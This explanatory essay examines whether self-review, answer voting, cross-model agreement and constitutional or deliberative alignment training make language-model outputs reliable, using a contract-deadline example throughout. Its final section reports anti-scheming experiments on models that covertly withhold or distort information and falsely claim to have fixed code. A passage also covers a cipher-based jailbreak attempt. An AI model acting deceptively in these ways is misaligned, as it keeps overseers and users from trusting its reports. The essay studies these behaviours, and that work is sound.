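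CorrectBench also has estimates of *c* and *w*. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification on three of the harder tests, it fixed 40.8 percent of wrong answers and made 7.5 percent of right ones wrong. At those rates, a review raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 84 percent of the first answers are right. Claude's rates were somewhat better on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, at 52.1 and 6.7 percent. But it got 88.3 percent right on that test without a review, and the formula predicts 88.5 percent with one, so the review is hardly worth doing. On GPQA, where it started at 32.3 percent, the same calculation gives about 51. These are only illustrations, because Tie and colleagues describe the answers under review as coming from different models, and Claude may correct its own mistakes at different rates.

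### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where models should benefit from rechecking their answers. Their clearest case is SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a long formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. All five models improved, with Mistral Large going from 34.6 to 65.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6 percent.

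How often Haiku's review fixed or spoiled answers depended heavily on the task. On SAT logic puzzles, it fixed about 74 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a broad reasoning benchmark, it fixed about 20 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled about 38 percent of the right ones, and accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 percent. The procedures differed slightly, since only the BBEH test had a separate critique step. A vendor who measured self-correction on logic puzzles could honestly report an excellent result, but customers could infer almost nothing from it about other work.

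Stav and colleagues had two LLM judges rate how easily a model could check an answer to each kind of task in BBEH. Accuracy tended to rise more after revision on tasks that were easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. The strongest models they tested, two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, gained much less on BBEH, moving from 80.9 to 82.3 percent on the questions without answer options. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself before it answers.

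When no answer is clearly right, a model asked to review its answer can change it without good reason. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues asked Haiku to reconsider its clue, it replaced the clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score got worse.

Checking the notice date in a contract summary seems closer to SAT than to Codenames, because anyone can compare the date with clause 14. But a model that misread the clause once may misread it again. Stav and colleagues did not test summaries, so their results don't show whether the ease of checking would outweigh the risk of repeated misreading.

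### Why models overlook their own mistakes

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tried to separate these causes by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model could then continue. One model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it came from the user but not when it appeared to be the model's own.

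Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own text ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own text rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the user has made the error, but only 28 percent of the time when the error is in its own text, has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, was 41.4 percent.

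Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5 percent figure and warns against reading it as the rate at which models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. The result was more modest for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. In the remaining cases the model may not have known the right answer, in which case presenting the mistake differently would not help.

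Adding the single word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. But Tsui added the word only after errors, and a product would have to add it after every answer, including the right ones. The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the model would then make wrong, so it measures something like *c* but not *w*.

Chat software labels each passage a model reads as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how often a model points out an error. They left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, added an identical copy under another label, and asked the model to audit the work. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by between 23 and 93 percentage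 points. Llama 3.3 70B never flagged wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but flagged the error in 86.7 percent of cases when the copy appeared as a stored memory.

This suggests that part of the problem is how products show a model its own work, which engineers can change. It also fits Anthropic's advice that developers use a fresh copy of the model for checks. But there were only 30 cases per combination, and the researchers counted how often a model named the error, not how often its final answer was right. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so flagging more errors doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A lawyer might still want errors flagged so she knows where to look.

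Li, who divides self-correction into detecting, locating and repairing an error, found that a model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily repair more of them. On 500 harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8 percent, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1 percent and repaired 29.1 percent. Claude could repair errors it hadn't detected because the repair prompt had it work through the problem again, and a fresh attempt sometimes succeeds even if the model never found the original fault. A model's statement that it has "found no errors" and its ability to fix errors are therefore separate things for a customer to test.

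Asking models to locate the error first didn't reliably help either. GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired fewer solutions when Li gave them their own guesses about which step was wrong than when they had no hint. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but in the results DeepSeek repaired 8 of 30 solutions with hints and 5 of 30 without. Gladys Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that models could often repair an error when told its true location, so inaccurate hints may well be the problem.

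DeepSeek was the most accurate model in Li's test and repaired the smallest share of its mistakes, 16.7 percent. Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips, so their remaining errors are mostly misunderstandings of the problem, which are harder to repair. This is plausible, and it would mean that *c* falls as *a* rises, so a more accurate model would have fewer errors to repair and would repair a smaller share of them. But with only 30 DeepSeek errors, the true repair rate could be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. Li also tested only wrong solutions, so the experiment did not measure *w*.

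### Models trained to backtrack

The strongest reply to this is that current reasoning models correct themselves differently. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, giving a model problems with known answers, letting it write out many attempts, and making the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. This training can reinforce backtracking. For example, a model might notice halfway through a solution that it leads to a negative number of apples, and start again.

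Unlike a review added afterwards, this backtracking happens before the model has given any answer, so its benefit is already part of *a*. An added review can only correct the mistakes that are left. The model was also trained on a great many problems with an answer key, which provided feedback on when a change of mind was worthwhile. Adding "check your answer" to a prompt provides no such feedback, and the instruction itself may suggest to the model that something is wrong.

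There is good evidence that the training affects this blind spot. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and on some tests they handled errors in their own text slightly better than errors in text from elsewhere. Ordinary training examples rarely show someone making a mistake and correcting it, but examples written by reasoning models often do. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on just 5,306 examples from reasoning models, the blind spot shrank by 76 percent.

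*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that models that reason in internal numbers instead of written text switched answers in 32 percent of cases, and that accuracy was 34 percent higher in those cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, so the switch looks like real correction of a superficial first guess. But those cases weren't a random sample, so switching may not have caused all of the difference.

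*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 solutions that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for competition problems. The wrong solutions contained more revision than the right ones, and more bursts of it late in the text. Hard problems probably cause both the revision and the errors. Still, a user who sees a model revise its work repeatedly near the end has some reason to trust the answer less.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reasoning model gains after it first reaches an answer. They tested eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked each place in the reasoning where the model reached a possible answer. More than 90 percent of the passages between one such answer and the next, which a reader would see as double-checking, only confirmed the earlier answer. Everything after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent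 of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning that contained either one possible answer or six. The models trained on six scored about 4 points higher, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Training a model on self-correction can therefore make it more accurate without making it much better at correcting itself. The study did not separately measure backtracking before the first answer, so these results don't count against it.

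Researchers have also trained models specifically to revise their answers. Zhang cites two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that do this with reinforcement learning. Tie and colleagues tested several other methods that use further training, with mixed results. SuperCorrect scored 70.2 percent on a mathematics test against a baseline of 41.7, while DCoT lost 15.6 points on GSM8K. But they used the same baseline score for methods built on different models, so some of SuperCorrect's lead may come from the specialised mathematics model it is built on.

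An ordinary review also gives mixed results with models that already reason well. In Zhang's tests, one reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started above 92 percent, fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31. Zhang's length limit cut off many of its reasoning texts, so it might do better with a higher limit. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its starting score on most tests, while another reasoning model, QwQ, improved on most of them. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Their makers may well have raised *c* and lowered *w*, but a buyer would need both rates, measured on work like his own, to know whether an extra review is worth paying for.

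### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer released a model called Reflection 70B and described it as the best open model in the world. He built it by further training one of Meta's Llama models on data from Glaive, a company founded by Sahil Chaudhary. The training taught the model to write out its reasoning and then point out, in a separately marked passage, any mistake it noticed before answering. Shumer reported that the model scored 99.2 percent on the math test GSM8K and 79.7 percent on MATH, a harder one, and he credited this technique for the scores.

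The GSM8K score of 99.2 should have raised doubts at once. Researchers pointed out that more than 1 percent of the benchmark's answers were probably wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score lower than that. Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the published model on a test of general knowledge. The model did no better than the older Llama 3 70B and clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, which Shumer had named as its starting point.

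Shumer said that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the files, and he gave some testers access to a version on a private server. It did better, but not as well as he had claimed, and the testers couldn't inspect what the server was running. Some users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Chaudhary denied that it was. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself.

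In October, Chaudhary published a longer explanation, with the files and code needed to repeat the tests. He had found a bug in his scoring program that had inflated the two mathematics results. His corrected figures were 95.2 percent on GSM8K and 70.8 percent on MATH. By his account, the developers had made an honest mistake and released the model without checking it properly.

Anyone could watch Reflection 70B write "I made a mistake" and change its answer. This visible self-correction made the model's scores easier to believe because it seemed to explain them, but it proved only that the model had learned to write such passages. Checking the scores required other people to run the same model on the same questions, and when they did, they could not reproduce the scores. Even the corrected score of 95.2 percent doesn't show whether the reflections helped. To find out, someone would have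 to train a second copy on the same problems with the reflections removed and compare the two.

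## Does agreement among several answers show that they are right?

Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on why the model makes mistakes. Random mistakes rarely recur across separate answers, but when a question is easy to misread, the model often misreads it the same way each time.

Researchers first used agreement among answers to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, which takes the most common of a model's own answers to a problem. They tested it with 40 answers to each problem. It raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They reasoned that many ways of solving a problem lead to the same right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different answers. The gain on CommonSenseQA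 was much smaller, from 79.0 to 80.7 percent. On a letter puzzle that their weakest model never solved, voting left the score at zero.

The method works only with answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or dates. It could select the notice date in the contract summary, but not the wording of the whole summary.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model reads a contract five times, each reading is right with probability *p*, and the only dates it ever gives are 30 September and 31 December. If the readings are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

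10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When each reading of a contract has a 70 percent chance of giving the right date, the majority of five readings is right about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 98 percent of the time. When a confusing layout lowers that chance to 20 percent, the majority of five is right only about 6 percent of the time, and more readings make it worse. The confusing layout also produces more agreement. At least four of the five readings give the same wrong date 74 percent of the time, whereas with a 70 percent chance of being right, at least four give the right date only 53 percent of the time.

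*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes how the vote settles on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows. That answer can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even if a model is right only 30 percent of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the wrong answers differ from one another.

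Real work mixes easy and misleading cases. Imagine 1,000 contracts, of which 900 are clear and 100 are misleading. A single reading has a 90 percent chance of getting the date right on a clear contract and a 20 percent chance on a misleading one. On average, a single reading gets 830 dates right, and a vote of five gets about 898. All five readings agree on about 564 contracts, but about 33 of those dates are wrong, or one in 17. A seller who knew only the overall accuracy of 83 percent and treated all contracts alike would expect a unanimous date to be wrong about once in 2,800.

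### Agreement as a hallucination detector

The same idea can flag doubtful answers instead of choosing among them. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares each sentence of an answer with other answers from the same model. The reasoning is that a model will repeat facts it has learned, while invented details will differ between answers. The method needs no database or access to the model's internal workings, and it did well on articles written by GPT-3.

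Comparing sentences is awkward because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest version, the measure is:

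semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten summaries that all give the same notice date have an entropy of 0. An even split between two dates gives 0.69, and ten different dates give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, usually with ten answers per question. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, semantic entropy rates the wrong one as more doubtful about 79 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true gave about 70 percent. The method also raises false alarms. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

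Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names one drug target on one attempt and another on the next. They write that it "does not guarantee factuality" because it doesn't help with systematic errors.

### How products turn agreement into a score

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses agreement among language models in its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answer with a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several models separately translate the answer into formal logic, and a mathematical solver tests the translation against the rules. The product reports a confidence score, which is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. The customer sets the minimum score to accept. If the translation reaches that minimum and its claims follow from the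 rules, the result is "VALID", and AWS recommends showing the answer to the user.

AWS warns that the translations may contain errors and that the solver's verdict depends on them. A score of 1.0 means only that all the models agreed, though it looks like certainty. If they all misread "last day for notice" as the renewal date, the score would still be 1.0. AWS says that a higher minimum score gives more accurate results, but it doesn't give an error rate for any setting.

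Cleanlab sells a "trustworthiness score" for answers from any model. The settings in LlamaIndex's *Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* show that the score can draw on agreement among several sampled answers and on the model's own assessment of its answer. Cleanlab suggests using an answer directly when its score is high and flagging it otherwise. NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration*, a guide to using the score with NVIDIA's software, describes a high score as "indicative of a correct response". That description is reasonable for a score based partly on agreement, but anyone who uses high-scoring answers without review needs to know how often they are wrong.

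### Mistakes that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. They counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer, whatever the wording. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

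Semantic entropy, which looks for disagreement among sampled answers, distinguished inconsistent errors from right answers well, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. This is almost true by definition, since there is no disagreement to detect when every sample agrees. It matters because better models make more of these self-consistent errors.

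Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question in each run. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases, compared with 52 percent of all cases, so strong agreement was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right. These figures imply that about 71 percent of the model's wrong majority answers (0.77 × 0.48 ÷ 0.52) came with that much agreement. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, the same calculation gives about 39 percent.

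These shares won't carry over directly to other work. GPQA is unusually hard, and some of its listed answers appear to be wrong. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the multiple-choice options, which a task like reviewing a contract doesn't have. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56 percent of cases.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Ding ran a smaller test on newer Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers agreed less often, but only 20 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 got only 58 percent of the questions right overall, which is surprisingly low for a model of its generation, so faulty answer keys or a problem in the setup may have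 inflated its error rate.

### Agreement between models from different companies

When a model repeats its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask another company's model. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly pair models to catch errors that one might miss. One example is Council, part of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, explains that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a third model acts as judge and summarises where they agree and differ. Microsoft tells users that they can then more confidently choose between the reports or combine them. The post gives no accuracy figures for Council. Its benchmark gains are for Critique, a separate feature in which a second model reviews and rewrites a draft.

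Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Ding found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong.

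Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too on only 9.6 percent of them. But that percentage is based on all of these questions, including those that Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, where there are more ways to be wrong. A second model may therefore expose many of the first one's mistakes and still tend to repeat the rest.

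How much is the second opinion worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

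Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and two models at the same correlation would be worth about 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of all items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. People often disagree about such sentences, and Kohli chose to include many contested ones. Unanimous models may well do better on plain facts.

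Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families helps. They asked 15 open-weight models to judge true and false claims, and found that up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their errors, *r*:

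shared error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims, then by the formula this should cut the shared error rate from about 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving both models' error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, would cut it to about 2.0 percent. In the experiment, pairing across families reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the internal activity, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A buyer would often do better to look for more accurate models than for models from different companies.

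Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 wrong. No vote among them could score above about 94.8 percent, because voting can only produce an answer that some model gave. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best one.

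None of these researchers tested Council, whose reports are much longer than a multiple-choice answer. Its two models also look things up, which may prevent some of the errors they would make from memory. But if both rely on the same mistaken web page, their reports will agree on the mistake.

### Using disagreement

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If one Council report gives 30 September as the last day for notice and the other gives 31 December, at least one of them is wrong, and the reader knows to check the contract. The summary of differences may therefore be more useful than the summary of agreements, provided the judge model doesn't miss a conflict.

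Unstable answers from a single model deserve review for a similar reason. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a "safety gate" in medical work, but only as one of several layers meant to reduce risk, not eliminate it. Agreement can also save money. In a simulation on his data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers converged and used 60 percent fewer samples on average, with no increase in errors.

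Researchers can look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues showed each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Depending on the data, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't expose a consistent misreading, because a model that misreads a deadline as 31 December will also reject the correct date, 30 September.

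A sensible policy for the 1,000 imaginary contracts would be to accept the unanimous dates provisionally and have a person read the other 436 contracts. If that person made no mistakes, the review would correct about 69 of the 102 errors left after the vote. The other 33 would be in the contracts nobody read, so the company would also need to check a random sample of those to estimate how many errors they contain.

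## Does training a model to criticise itself by written principles make it safe?

This kind of training makes harmful behaviour rarer, sometimes much rarer, but a lower rate on a developer's tests does not show that the model will follow its principles in every situation. The self-criticism also ends before release, so it shapes the model customers use but does not check each answer they receive.

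### How constitutional training works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without collecting tens of thousands of human judgments about which answers are harmful.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would usually comply with a harmful request. They gave it 182,831 requests meant to provoke bad answers, about three quarters of them written by a language model. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. They next ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the idea. Each pair of critique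 and rewrite instructions is a "principle". The researchers had 16 principles and ran four rounds per request, drawing one at random for each round.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example paired an original request with a revised answer, leaving out the bad first answer and the critique. The researchers also mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

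In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate model compared them using a written principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and estimated the probability that each was the better one. The researchers combined these machine judgments of harm with human judgments of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that scored higher.

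The critique produces training data. The method does not make the finished model write a critique before it answers, and a different model does the judging in the second phase. A developer can add a review step to a product, but that is a separate feature with its own costs and error rate.

### What Anthropic measured in 2022

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better reply at each step. They converted about 8,000 choices on harmlessness and 10,000 on helpfulness into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The model trained with both the critique-and-revision phase and the ranking phase scored as clearly more harmless than models trained on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. The model trained with only critique and revision was less harmless than the one trained on human judgements of harm, so much of the gain in harmlessness came from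 the ranking phase.

An Elo score only compares one model with another. Under the usual formula, a lead of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about 64 percent of the time, whether the two models give harmful answers once in ten requests or once in ten thousand. The researchers also used a model trained to imitate human ratings to estimate harmfulness on an absolute scale from 0 to 4. On 64 hand-picked requests, these scores fell during training, but the researchers warned that they might not be well calibrated.

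The comparison with human feedback was also tilted somewhat towards the new method. The model trained on human feedback had learned from crowdworkers who tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a reply that explained an objection over one that dodged the question, if both were equally harmless. The new instruction is sensible, but it probably accounts for part of the constitutional model's lead.

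Bai and colleagues tested how much the self-criticism contributed by skipping it and asking for a revision straight away. Small models produced safer revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The researchers also found that many of their largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, although its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. A model can therefore improve an answer after criticising it badly, and a plausible critique is weak evidence that the revision fixed the right thing.

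Too much training against the preference model made the assistant harsh with some users. The assistant also added stock reassurance to most of its replies to provocative requests, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". These phrases presumably scored well with the preference model, which is a proxy for the principles. Reinforcement learning raises the score whether or not the replies follow the principles.

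The paper's main tests measured helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, not whether the assistant got dates right or behaved well when it could send emails and delete files. Bai and colleagues listed resistance to determined attack as a remaining issue and asked whether anyone could make models "essentially immune" to it. They also warned that a method that needs less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not observed closely.

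### Repeating it with small models

More than two years later, Xue Zhang repeated the procedure in *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) with Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as Anthropic's model. The share of harmful test requests that the model complied with fell from 71 to 42 percent. Zhang describes this as a reduction of 40.8 percent, which is correct in relative terms, but the trained model still complied with about two in five requests.

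The model also got worse at conversation. Its average score on a test of two-turn dialogues fell by 9.8 percent, with most of the loss in the second turn. Some answers ended by repeating the same polite farewell over and over. Zhang traced this to the model's own revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model learned to imitate in the next round of training. Constitutional training can therefore reinforce a model's existing flaws. Zhang suggests that only larger models can improve themselves this way, but an experiment on one small model can't establish that, and a simple filter on the revisions might have prevented the repetition.

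Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique step on its own. They took four models of similar size, disabled their tendency to refuse, and had each one answer 90 harmful requests, criticise its answers and rewrite them, with no further training. The two models built on Llama became much less harmful. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, mostly because they didn't identify their answers as harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. The ordinary Llama model often identified the harm but kept the dangerous content and added a warning.

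All four models still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they could often identify harm when a question pointed to it. Disabling Qwen's refusals had also damaged its moral judgement, which fell almost to chance on one test. That may explain part of its failure. Even so, the results show that different models can produce very different criticism from the same written principle.

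### From "trained on principles" to "obeys the principles"

A buyer who trusts a model because of its constitution assumes that the developer wrote good principles and that they cover the harm the buyer is worried about. The buyer also assumes that some model applied those principles correctly to sample requests, that training on those samples gave the product matching habits, and that the habits hold in situations unlike the samples.

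Publishing the constitution shows only what the principles are. Tests like those of Bai and colleagues can show that training produced the intended behaviour on requests similar to those used in training. The largest gap in the evidence is about how the model behaves when a customer gives it tools, documents and goals that nobody anticipated.

The gap exists because a model can learn more than one lesson from the same good examples. Suppose a developer trains an agent on cases in which it declines to send a termination notice without approval. The agent might learn to get approval before acting on anyone's behalf, or it might learn only to be careful with termination notices. Both habits fit the examples, but only the first would lead the agent to ask before deleting an old draft contract that was in its way.

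Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed something similar in real models. Before the usual training on examples of good behaviour, they trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. Two models then trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described.

The last assumption, that the principles cover the errors that matter, is easier to check but just as easy to overlook. A model could follow every principle about harm, fairness and honesty and still give the wrong last day for notice, 31 December, because it misread clause 14.

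### Training a model to reason about the rules

OpenAI's approach, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the text of the rules as well as examples of following them. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), constitutional training uses written principles only to generate training labels, so the model never learns the principles themselves. That fairly describes the 2022 method, but Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents about its constitution.

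OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each sample request, it gives the model the relevant section of its safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model has to learn to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a model with access to the policy scores the answers.

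This does change how the model handles a customer's request. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick and refuses. This is closer to reviewing each answer, but the model mostly examines the request and need not check what it then writes. Nothing outside the model confirms that it has recalled the right rule or recalled it accurately.

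OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Improving on both matters because a model can easily do better on the first by refusing more of everything. But o1 also differed from those models in its general ability to reason, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the safety training from the effect of longer reasoning.

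Later work on small open models found that the method leaves some of the old behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six such models on reasoning written by seven stronger ones, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time, so the models had learned the safe response but did not give it reliably.

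The trained model's internal processing also resembled the original model's more closely for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one whose processing least resembled the original model's. On three sets of attacks, this cut the success rate by 28 to 35 percent on average, with some loss of general ability. The size of the effect may differ in OpenAI's models, which are much larger and learn from their own reasoning instead of a teacher model's. Still, the result gives buyers a reason to be wary of a demonstration in which a model reasons correctly about a policy once.

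### The anti-scheming experiments

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the same training to a harder problem, scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another goal. Since nobody can observe a model's goals directly, the researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The list forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations and, if it can't comply, to refuse and alert someone. Different researchers built the tests using different methods, and the tests covered more than 180 simulated environments, so the experiment did test whether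 the training carried over to new situations.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two results are roughly thirtyfold reductions, and are among the best evidence that a model can learn to apply written principles in settings it has not seen. The third is much weaker. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the training only halved the rate of deception, to about one conversation in seven. A model might, for example, claim to have fixed code that it had not fixed. OpenAI cautions that it measured this rate differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, and writes that it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

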